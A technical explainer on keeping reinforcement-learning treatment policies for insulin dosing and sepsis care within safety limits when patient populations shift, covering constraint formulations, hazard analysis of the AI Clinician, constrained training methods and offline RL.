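# Keeping adaptive clinical decision policies within safety limits as patient populations shift

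## Treatment policies, safety limits and changing patients

An adaptive clinical decision policy is software that recommends or gives a treatment according to a patient's changing condition. It may suggest an insulin dose before a meal, or set the rate of a drug infusion in intensive care and revise it every few hours. Developers usually build such a policy from the records of past patients, and some policies go on learning from new patients once a hospital uses them. Because a bad dose can injure or kill, the people responsible also set safety limits, which are stated bounds on harm or on the actions the policy may take. They can check whether the policy stays within those limits only on the patients they have. Later patients may be older, respond differently to the same drug or receive different care alongside it, so a policy that stayed within its limits on one group may exceed them on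 the next.

Diabetes and sepsis recur in this research. In diabetes, the body makes too little insulin or responds weakly to it, so glucose builds up in the blood. Injected insulin lowers glucose, but too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose. Clinicians commonly define hypoglycaemia as glucose below 70 mg/dL and consider values below 54 mg/dL serious. Symptoms range from shaking and confusion to seizures and loss of consciousness. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. Blood pressure often falls dangerously, and clinicians raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels.

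### A treatment as a sequence of decisions

Doctors rarely decide a whole course of treatment at once. An intensive-care doctor treating a patient with sepsis, for example, must decide whether and when to start antibiotics, fluids, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, and then keep adjusting them (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, 2019). Statisticians call a set of rules for such a course of treatment a dynamic treatment regime. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) equates this with a policy, the computer science term for a rule that maps current information about a patient to a treatment action.

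Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning that learns a policy for a sequence of decisions by maximising a total reward. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) lists the parts of an RL problem that must be specified: states, actions, transitions, rewards, a horizon and a policy. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) defines each of these for insulin dosing in simulated patients.

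The state is the information available when the policy makes a decision. In the simulator of Kwon and colleagues, the policy makes a decision every five minutes and receives 14 numbers each time. These include the glucose sensor's reading and its trend, the insulin still active from earlier doses, the carbohydrate still in the gut, the time of day, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. The action is a dose of insulin (a bolus) and a quantity of carbohydrate to eat, either of which may be zero. The policy does not control slow background insulin. The simulator also blocks some of the policy's recommendations. For instance, it blocks any bolus while the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL and allows at most eight boluses a day.

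The transition is the step from one state to the next, written as $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here it comes from equations for digestion, insulin absorption and glucose uptake, plus random noise, but no one knows the equations that govern a real patient's physiology.

Kwon and colleagues score each step with a reward based on the glucose that the simulator forecasts for the next two hours, because a dose can look harmless at first and cause trouble later. For example, if a patient takes a second dose before the first has finished working, the effects add up, a problem known as insulin stacking. The reward penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose because lows are the more acute danger, and a separate cost has to stay under a ceiling during training. They trained with a horizon (the period over which rewards count)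 of one day, or 288 decisions, and tested on seven-day runs.

The policy itself is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. RL searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Everything turns on $R$. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy with blood-pressure targets as its only reward could do long-term harm through excessive vasopressor doses.

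The same terms apply to sepsis treatment. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a policy whose state summarises 48 variables from the intensive-care record. Every four hours, the policy selects one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, which gives 25 possible actions. The reward depends on whether the patient survives.

This framework is called a Markov decision process. It assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. That is true only if the state contains everything that matters. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of RL in health care, a clinical state typically combines demographics, vital signs, laboratory tests and other biomarkers. These leave out a good deal of relevant information. In the insulin simulator, for example, the 14 numbers don't include the patient's sensitivity to insulin.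 Two patients can therefore have identical states, receive identical doses and end up with quite different glucose levels, and missing information of this kind causes much of the trouble with changing patients.

### Learning from records and learning by acting

Most clinical policies come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from past records. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the hospital records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes, covering 119,941 days of treatment, with each day divided into seven time steps. They first trained a patient model to predict how glucose would change under a given treatment, then trained the policy against that model. The reward was tied to keeping glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL), and a second training signal kept the policy's doses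 close to what clinicians had prescribed. They compared its recommendations with physicians' before running a feasibility trial in 16 patients.

The behaviour policy is how treatments were chosen in such records, usually by clinicians. Offline RL can learn about an action only in situations where the behaviour policy took it often enough. Clinicians also had reasons for their choices, some of which are missing from the records.

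A contextual bandit chooses one action for each patient or occasion, observes only that action's outcome, and adjusts its next choices. Zhao cites HeartSteps, a line of research on phone prompts that encourage physical activity, as an early application. An ineffective prompt does little harm, and the response arrives quickly. The method is simple, but a standard contextual bandit does not account for the effect of today's action on tomorrow's state. That may be tolerable for walking prompts, but it is a serious omission for insulin, because the breakfast dose is still working when the next decision comes.

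### Locked and continuously learning policies

"Adaptive" can mean that a policy adjusts its recommendation to the patient, or that the policy's rule itself changes. Every insulin policy described so far is adaptive in the first sense. It will normally recommend more insulin when glucose is high, which a rule that never changes can also do.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a locked model in its digital health glossary as one that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. A locked policy therefore changes only when its maker issues a new version, while a continuously learning policy updates itself from new patient data during use. FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, splits such adaptation into a learning stage, in which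 the algorithm works out a change from new data, and an updating stage, in which the changed version goes into use. After an update, the same patient with the same readings could get a different dose. The agency treated locked and continuously learning algorithms as ends of a spectrum, and a locked policy that its maker retrains every few months falls between them.

A policy locked after testing in January is still the same policy in December, but the patients it treats may have changed. A continuously learning policy might adapt well to that change or learn the wrong thing from it, and the January test no longer describes the policy in use.

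### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data that developers used to build or test a policy and the patients whom it now treats. It helps to write down where the difference can enter. The probability of a whole course of treatment is

$$p(s_0)\,\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

that is, the chance that a patient arrives in starting state $s_0$, multiplied at every step by the chance that the policy picks a given action and the chance that the patient then moves to a given next state.

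In a case-mix shift, different kinds of patients arrive, which changes $p(s_0)$. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give the example of an urban hospital that acquires primary care practices in a rural area. The hospital then treats a different population, although its software has not changed and each patient may respond to treatment just as similar patients did before.

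A response shift changes $P$, so patients now respond differently to the same treatment than earlier patients with the same recorded state did. Infection or steroids can weaken the effect of insulin, so a dose that used to bring a glucose reading of 220 mg/dL into range no longer does. If the state doesn't record steroid use, the policy can't distinguish patients taking steroids from the earlier ones. Kwon and colleagues create this kind of shift deliberately by training a policy on one simulated patient and testing it on others with different insulin sensitivity and absorption rates.

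Practice shift is a change in how clinicians treat, measure or record. It can alter $P$, when patients start to receive another drug alongside the policy's, and it can alter what the entries in $s$ mean. In the *Supplement* to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues report the effect of new diagnosis codes and payment groups for sepsis introduced by the US public insurance agency. Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, while the reported death rate among patients with the diagnosis fell, as would be expected if milder cases had begun to receive the diagnosis. From the data alone, this could be mistaken for a case-mix shift or better treatment. Changes in measurement can matter just as much. The supplement cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, when the test was ordered mattered more to a predictive model than the result. Making a test routine may therefore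 disrupt a model's predictions even if patients' health has not changed.

A policy-induced shift is a change in patients, care or data caused by using the policy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts death. The clinical team sees a high predicted risk and gives supportive care instead of life-saving treatment, the patient dies, and the death is recorded as a correct prediction. Retraining on those records would strengthen the error. Researchers call the general phenomenon performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which developers fit a model, its release changes the data distribution, they refit the model, and the distribution changes again.

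Terminology varies a good deal between papers. Finlayson and colleagues use the term "dataset shift". FDA's glossary uses "data drift" for a change in a model's inputs over time, and *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift in deployed machine learning* uses "population drift" and "covariate shift" for the same general problem. A cause can also belong to more than one category. For example, a new guideline can change both which patients a hospital admits and how it treats them, so the case mix and the practice shift together.

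### Why a policy is more exposed than a prediction

Any model can fail when the patient population changes, but a treatment policy has an additional weakness because its actions affect which patient states it is applied to next. Gottesman and colleagues describe this as the main difference between reinforcement learning (RL) and one-time prediction, since an RL system's output affects both the patient's future health and the treatments still available.

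When a model forecasts glucose an hour ahead and nobody acts on the forecast, an error at noon does not affect the patient's glucose at one o'clock, and the next forecast starts from an ordinary reading. But when a policy that learned from patients of average insulin sensitivity doses someone unusually sensitive, its error changes the patient's state. At noon it recommends an amount that would have suited the patients in its data, and by two o'clock glucose is falling fast with much of the insulin still active. Clinicians seldom let patients get into that state, so the records contain few examples of what to do there. The policy's next recommendation is therefore an extrapolation, and a poor one leads to an even rarer state.

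According to Zhao, a test of a predictor has to show whether it stays accurate in a new population, while a test of a policy has to show whether it stays accurate in the states patients reach after the policy has changed their treatment. The further a policy departs from clinicians' past practice, the more of its proposed treatment is untried.

Feedback can also help the patient. A policy that gives too little insulin soon receives a higher glucose reading and can give more, whereas a single prediction cannot correct itself. But injected insulin cannot be removed, so an underdose is much easier to correct than an overdose. The difference between treatment policies and prediction models is also one of degree, since a mortality forecast that changes care has become part of the treatment.

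### How a change of patients alone can break a limit

An invented example shows the simplest of these failures. Suppose a hospital allows an insulin policy to cause low glucose on at most 4% of patient-days, where a patient-day is one patient treated for one day. The hospital treats two groups of patients, and the policy causes low glucose on 2% of patient-days in group A and 12% in group B. The policy is locked, and both rates stay constant.

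| Share of patient-days (A / B) | Low-glucose days from A | Low-glucose days from B | Overall rate | Limit of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 3% | met |
| 70% / 30% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 5% | broken |

When the developers tested the policy, group A made up 90% of patient-days and the overall rate was 3%. Group B's share later grew to 30%, which raised the overall rate to 5%, above the 4% limit, although neither the policy nor any patient's response had changed. If $q$ is group B's share, the overall rate in per cent is $2(1-q) + 12q = 2 + 10q$, which exceeds 4 when group B makes up more than 20% of patient-days. The original test was sound for its mix of patients. Group B's own rate was 12% throughout, three times the overall limit, even while the hospital was in compliance.

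A response shift could produce almost the same overall rate. If the mix stays at 90% and 10% but group A's rate rises from 2% to 4%, the overall rate is 4.8%. The hospital can tell the two kinds of shift apart if it records which group each patient belongs to, because it can then count the patients and calculate the rate in each group. If the groups differ only in something unmeasured, such as insulin sensitivity, an increase in group B patients will look in the data as though the same kind of patient had begun to respond differently to the same dose.

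## Turning clinical hazards into testable limits

The hospital in the last example already had a limit of low glucose on at most 4% of patient-days. Safety work usually starts with only a worry, such as "the dose might change too suddenly". Before testing a policy against that worry, the people responsible must decide which patients are at risk, which action is unsafe, at what threshold, over what period, and whether one threshold suits every group.

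### From a hazard to a number

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) applied these steps to vasopressors in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They first mapped the clinical workflow, in which a doctor proposes a dose, sees the policy's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant then asked what would happen if someone omitted each activity or did it unnecessarily, late or incorrectly. They found six hazards, including a missing dose, a late dose and a sudden change between two consecutive doses.

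Jia and colleagues examined sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sharp drop in dose can quickly cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. They listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change, only some of which involve the policy. A kinked line or a nurse's calculation error could also cause one, and no limit on the policy's recommendations would prevent that.

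The chosen threshold was a dose change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doses above 0.5 already count as high, and clinicians rarely go above 1.0. The threshold also suited the policy's five dose levels, because a jump between zero and the top level (median 0.786) exceeds it. A jump from the lowest non-zero level (median 0.04) to the top is 0.746, so it passes despite being almost as large.

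They then counted the patients who had at least one such change during treatment. Of 2,160 test patients, 3% did under the clinicians' recorded doses and 35% did under the original policy. After they gave the policy information about the previous dose and penalised large jumps in training, the share fell to 8%. Their written requirement was that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice", and they judged that 8% met it. That is nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and since the requirement contained no number, another team could reasonably have failed the same policy.

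Diabetes specialists have settled more of these choices. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) recommends that people using glucose sensors spend less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL (less than 1% for older adults) and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. These percentages are measured over at least 14 days, with the sensor active for 70% of that period. 4% of a day is about 58 minutes, and 1% is about 14 minutes. The goals apply to each person's treatment, and a clinician should ease or change therapy for someone who misses them. A developer who applies the same 4% to a population average sets a much weaker limit.

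### Average, probabilistic and hard limits

The usual way to write an average limit is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost $C$ and a ceiling $d$ to the reward problem described earlier. In the notation of Kwon and colleagues, the policy must solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

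Suppose $C$ is 1 for every five-minute reading below 70 mg/dL and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 1. A day has 288 readings, so a limit of 4% of the time becomes $d = 11.5$. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, a low reading at the end of the day would count about 6% as much as one at the start, and $d$ would no longer be a number of readings. Kwon and colleagues used a cost that combined forecast glucose risk with penalties for intervening too often, so their ceiling does not translate directly into minutes of low glucose. They checked separately that the total cost tracked standard clinical measures.

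An average of 11.5 low readings could mean that every patient spends about an hour a day with low glucose, or that one patient in ten spends more than nine hours low and the rest none.

A probabilistic limit restricts how many patients have a bad event at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(\text{at least one } s_t \text{ is unsafe}\big) \le \delta.$$

A probabilistic limit might allow at most 5% of patients to have any glucose reading below 54 mg/dL during a day. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) links this kind of limit to the average limit. The probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than the sum of the probabilities at each step, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping that expected number below the allowed probability $\delta$ therefore guarantees the probabilistic limit.

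The guarantee is conservative because low readings come in runs. If 5% of patients each have one half-hour episode of six low readings, the policy just meets the probabilistic limit, but the expected number of unsafe readings is 0.3 per patient, six times the ceiling of 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a suitably chosen cost function and notes that a policy can still meet the probabilistic limit and fail the cumulative one.

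Averaging over time creates the opposite problem. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that a high average probability of being in a safe state is necessary but not sufficient for safety. If 99% of readings are safe, about three a day are unsafe, so every patient could still have a low every day.

A hard limit applies at every step without exception:

$$c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi \quad \text{with probability 1, for every } t.$$

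The simplest limit to apply at every step is a maximum dose. A cap on a running total can also be applied this way, as Wachi and colleagues show, because the software can track what remains. If the daily cap is 40 units of insulin and the patient has had 34, the next dose can be at most 6. Developers can verify these dose limits by checking the software, because it controls the dose. It doesn't control the patient's glucose, so guaranteeing that glucose will never fall below 54 mg/dL would require knowing how each patient responds to every dose. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), every-step limits are hard for a policy to learn, and developers often enforce them with a separate safety filter.

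Wachi and colleagues observe that the stricter forms usually give more safety and less reward. Zhao argues that an expected limit may not be enough where a rare violation is severe, and that limits on individual actions and clinicians' authority may then be necessary. When the mix of patients changes, a policy can start to violate an average or probabilistic limit. A ceiling of 10 units per dose will still hold, but 10 units may be far too much for the new patients.

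A test has to measure the same quantity that the limit restricts. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) required a simulated delivery vehicle to spend no longer than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. They checked the average per mission, which was 15.5 steps in random trials, but an average of 15.5 can include many missions well over 20. When they kept the same policy and changed only the starting conditions, placing the vehicle close to an obstacle, even the average rose to 23.5.

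Testing a limit also requires enough patients. Suppose a limit allows serious hypoglycaemia in at most 1% of patients. Finding no cases among 100 patients is weak evidence that the limit is met, because even a true rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in twenty. It takes 299 patients without a case to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

### One limit for each group

In the earlier insulin example, the hospital met its 4% limit while group B, with a tenth of the patient-days, had low glucose at three times that rate. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the rates in groups A and B in per cent (2 and 12 in the example), the limit requires only that

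$$0.9a + 0.1b \le 4.$$

With $a$ at 2, $b$ could rise to 22 before the hospital exceeded its limit. If the developers made the policy safer for group A, lowering $a$ to 1, $b$ could rise to 31. A policy trained to maximize reward with this as its only limit could use all of that allowance, for instance by dosing group B more aggressively to avoid high glucose. If group B were a smaller share of patients, $b$ could rise even higher before the hospital exceeded its limit.

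The obvious remedy is to set a separate limit for each group, and those limits may need to differ. Take another invented population, in which younger adults make up 80% and spend 2% of their time below 70 mg/dL, while older adults make up 20% and spend 3%. The overall figure is 2.2%, and both groups are under 4%. But the older adults spend three times as long below 70 mg/dL as the 1% limit the American Diabetes Association recommends for them.

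Age is a coarse way to divide patients. *Ageing well with diabetes* cites a study of older adults with type 1 diabetes in which Trawley and colleagues found that the uniform goal of more than 50% time in range was too low for those who are not frail and use real-time sensors. The review calls for goals that reflect frailty, other illnesses and the technology a person uses. Dividing patients more finely gives better limits but leaves fewer patients to test each limit. Testing a 1% limit of the kind above in each of ten groups would take about 3,000 patients in total, even if nobody came to harm.

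### The AI Clinician's four hazards

Researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018 as a proof-of-concept policy for choosing fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. They trained it on intensive-care records to favour survival at 90 days. Members of the same group later worked with safety engineers at the University of York to define what the policy should not do. Their work, reported in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), followed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS).

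*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out six stages: safety scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. The process starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, which here includes the clinical setting as well as the software. It ends with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the component is safe enough for a stated use. If a test fails, the team can return to any earlier stage, including the safety requirements. Festor and colleagues did not cover data management or deployment testing in this project.

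They had no expert consensus on sepsis treatment and no realistic simulator for finding limits, so they relied on clinical experts and the literature. They defined four scenarios, covering too little and too much of each drug, and counted how often clinicians' recorded choices matched these scenarios in 984,269 data points. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

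| Patients at risk | Unsafe choice | Data points at risk | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL/hour of fluid | 29,089 (2.9%) | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B: blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 (12.1%) | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: blood pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 (0.06%) | 356 (53.8%) |
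| D: blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 and more than 10 L of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose, above 240 mL/hour | 9,409 (1%) | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The rate of unsafe choices depends heavily on the denominator. Clinicians made one of the four unsafe choices in about 2.2% of all data points, but they left very low blood pressure largely untreated in more than half of the data points where it occurred. A limit on the overall rate would mostly reflect how rarely patients get into danger.

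Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for any decision that matched a scenario. They found by trial and error that this was the amount needed to change the policy's behaviour. Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe choices. On the same records, the original policy made 20,079 and the retrained policy made 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians. (The table's four counts for clinicians add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the reported total. Decisions that match two scenarios or a misprint could explain the gap.) These counts come from patients whom clinicians were treating, so they don't show how often patients treated under the policy would have ended up in the four situations.

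The retrained policy also recommended low-dose vasopressors more often, and Festor and colleagues suggest this may correct previously untreated low blood pressure. Another possible explanation is that Scenario A applies only when the patient receives no vasopressor, so even a very small dose avoids the penalty, whether or not it raises blood pressure.

### Penalties and exclusions

In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Festor and Komorowski recall that Jia had identified the original hazard as the absence of hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions. The team responded with penalties, which discourage such decisions but do not rule them out. After retraining, 18,929 choices remained that the team's clinicians had defined as hazardous.

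A penalty lowers an action's score but does not forbid the action. Suppose survival scores 100 points and death scores −100. A penalty of 30 is then equivalent to a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival, because the two outcomes differ by 200 points. If an unsafe choice appears in the records, rightly or wrongly, to improve survival by more than that, training will still favour it. Wrong estimates are most likely where data are scarce, and scenario C has only 661 data points. A larger penalty raises the threshold but does not remove the trade-off. Zhao concludes that developers should not express hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them away.

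That argument works best where clinicians agree on the exclusion, and in sepsis they often don't. Festor and colleagues found no clear threshold for low or high blood pressure, so they repeated their comparison across a range of thresholds. The original policy made fewer unsafe choices than clinicians in three scenarios, with no statistically significant difference in scenario C. They also call central venous pressure a poor proxy for fluid volume, though it was the closest measure in their data. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives 65 mmHg as the traditional blood-pressure target in sepsis but describes a growing recognition that no single target is appropriate. A penalty that grows as pressure falls would avoid the abrupt cutoff of a hard rule at 55 mmHg, which would treat patients at 54 and 56 as entirely different cases.

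Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" choices were probably deliberate. In scenario A, such choices were more common in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, so doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients receiving end-of-life care probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. After bleeding around the brain, doctors may raise blood pressure to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries. This treatment would count as a mistake under scenario B, and a hard rule based on that scenario would block it.

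Penalties therefore make sense in the middle range, where clinicians disagree, with firm exclusions kept for the extremes they agree on. Giving insulin while glucose is already below 60 mg/dL is a good candidate for exclusion, and Kwon and colleagues block it with a fixed rule in a separate check on the policy's recommendations. Zhao recommends that developers list every hard and soft limit, name the people who chose them, and test how much the policy changes when the weights change. For the AI Clinician, that would mean retraining with penalties well above and below 30 and reporting unsafe choices separately for each scenario, since scenario A alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the clinicians' total.

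## Training a policy to respect the limits

The AI Clinician team found its 30-point penalty by trial and error, and a penalty set by hand can easily be too weak or too strong. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot for running in a circle and penalised it for leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot committed an enormous number of safety violations. With a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. In constrained training, developers set the limit and the algorithm works out the weight.

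### A penalty that adjusts itself

Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, which must not exceed $d$. The Lagrangian method turns this average limit into

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of cost, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation". Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm runs the current policy on a batch of simulated patients and adjusts it to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It then compares the batch's measured cost $\hat{J}_C$ with the limit and updates the multiplier:

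$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises when cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, used this rule to train sepsis policies on simulated patients. Their cost counts how many of three danger signs are present at a decision: a vasopressor dose at or above a cap, blood lactate of at least 4.0 mmol/L, or oxygen saturation of 88% or less. The limit on the average is 0.1, or one danger sign per ten decisions, and $\eta$ is 0.05. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.50 and the latest batch has an average cost of 0.30. The new multiplier is

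$$0.50 + 0.05 \times (0.30 - 0.10) = 0.51.$$

Under the old multiplier, an action that adds 0.10 to the reward and 0.20 to the cost had a net value of $0.10 - 0.50 \times 0.20 = 0$. Its net value is now −0.002, so training starts to discourage it. If the next batch has a cost of 0.04, $\lambda$ falls to 0.507.

Each update changes $\lambda$ only slightly. A training run of 200,000 decisions in batches of 2,048 allows about 97 updates, so a steady cost of 0.30 would raise $\lambda$ by less than 1 over the whole run.

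The delay can make the cost swing above and below the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the multiplier accumulates past violations, so it keeps rising while cost is above the limit and peaks just as cost gets back to it. The policy then becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls, and cost climbs again. They damped the swings in simulated robots by adding one term that responds to the size of the current violation and another that responds to how fast cost is rising. A developer who stops training at the wrong point in a swing may keep a policy that breaks the limit, so the swings matter even when training takes place in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody.

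### Small steps within a trust region

Convergence results for the Lagrangian method concern the final policy and allow earlier ones to break the limit. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy near the limit too. From the current policy $\pi_k$, the algorithm finds the next one by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad D(\pi,\pi_k) \le \kappa.$$

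The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the extra total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the current policy there, and $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost. The states come from the current policy, and the actions come from the proposed one. $D$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ on average, and the policies within distance $\kappa$ of the current one form the trust region.

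The first constraint estimates the new policy's cost using data from patients treated under the old policy, so the estimate is reliable only for small policy changes. If the new policy gave much larger insulin doses, patients would reach low glucose levels that are rare in the old batch. The algorithm therefore takes a small step, collects a new batch and repeats. If no step within the trust region would meet the limit, the algorithm ignores reward and takes a step chosen only to lower cost.

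Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy's cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. The allowance above $d$ can be large. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 1,400 times $\epsilon$. Even an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows an excess of 14, when a cost of 1 at every step for ever would total only 100. In practice CPO did far better than this bound. It kept cost close to the limit in robot simulations, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often over- or under-corrected. Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better, so CPO's advantage is unsettled. A variant, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), first improves reward within the trust region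 and then moves to the closest policy that meets the limit.

Both the Lagrangian method and CPO control an average over the training patients and assume that future patients will arrive in the same mix and respond in the same way. A case-mix shift can break the limit, as it did in the earlier hospital example. Response and practice shifts can break it by changing what follows a dose. Kwon and colleagues call such guarantees distribution-dependent, and the policies they trained under a limit often broke it on unseen simulated diabetes patients. Both methods collect new data after each update, so they account for the new states a changed policy leads to, but only as the simulator represents them. If clinicians start to treat patients differently because of the policy, the simulator will not show it.

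### Offline data and untried doses

Offline RL cannot collect a new batch. Many offline methods learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the predicted total reward from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. They fit it to the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the value of the best-looking treatment in the next state.

Taking the maximum tends to select overestimates. Suppose three insulin doses are each truly worth 10 points in some state. The records contain hundreds of examples of two of them, with estimates of 10.1 and 9.8. The third appears only twice, both times in patients who happened to do well, so its estimate is 14. The target uses 14, and the error spreads to every earlier state that leads to this one. A policy that could experiment would try the third dose and correct the estimate.

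Conservative Q-learning (CQL) counters this by adding a penalty to the training loss, averaged over the records:

$$w\Big(\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{recorded}})\Big).$$

The first part is a smooth version of the maximum, and reducing it lowers the highest values most. In the example, about 97% of the reduction applies to the dose valued at 14. The second part raises the value of the dose the patient received. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the penalty.

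*MedGym* includes a small test of this. The researchers trained policies on pooled records from 100 simulated patients and tested them on 10 others. After 96 hours, the mean score on a version of the SOFA organ failure scale, where lower is better, was 9.34 with an ordinary Q-learning method and 6.98 with CQL. The records came from trained policies with small random changes to their doses, so the test left out the unrecorded reasons behind real clinicians' choices.

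Another approach is to keep the learned policy near the behaviour policy where data are thin. A developer might let the policy depart from clinicians' habits only for doses with at least 50 examples in similar patients. The type 2 diabetes policy described earlier was trained with a softer version of this rule. *MedGym* also tests a "guarded" form of CQL that penalises combinations of state and treatment far from the centre of the data. Distance from the centre is a rough guide to whether the data cover a treatment, because if clinicians gave either no vasopressor or a high dose, a middle dose would lie near the centre even though nobody had tried it.

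A policy that stays close to the records can still break a safety limit. Clinicians in the sepsis records often left very low blood pressure largely untreated, and a conservative policy could learn to do the same. To enforce a limit offline, developers must also estimate the cost that the limit caps, and overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. These methods also assume that a treatment common in the records still works as it did. After a response shift, a familiar dose may be harmful, but the many old examples of it will make its estimate look reliable. A case-mix shift can bring in patients for whom even the usual doses have few examples.

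### A held-out test before release

Seldonian methods return a policy only if it passes a safety test. The developer sets a limit and a confidence level, and the algorithm splits the data into two parts. It trains a candidate policy on one part and uses the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

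Suppose a policy may seriously harm at most 4% of patients, the developer needs 95% confidence that it meets this limit, and held-out patients can be observed under the candidate policy. If 4 of 200 are harmed, the observed rate is 2%, but the upper bound is about 4.5%, so the algorithm returns no policy. If 10 of 500 are harmed, the observed rate is also 2%, but the upper bound is about 3.4%, so the policy passes. If the developer uses past records instead, they must estimate how those patients would have fared under the candidate, which adds uncertainty and usually requires more data.

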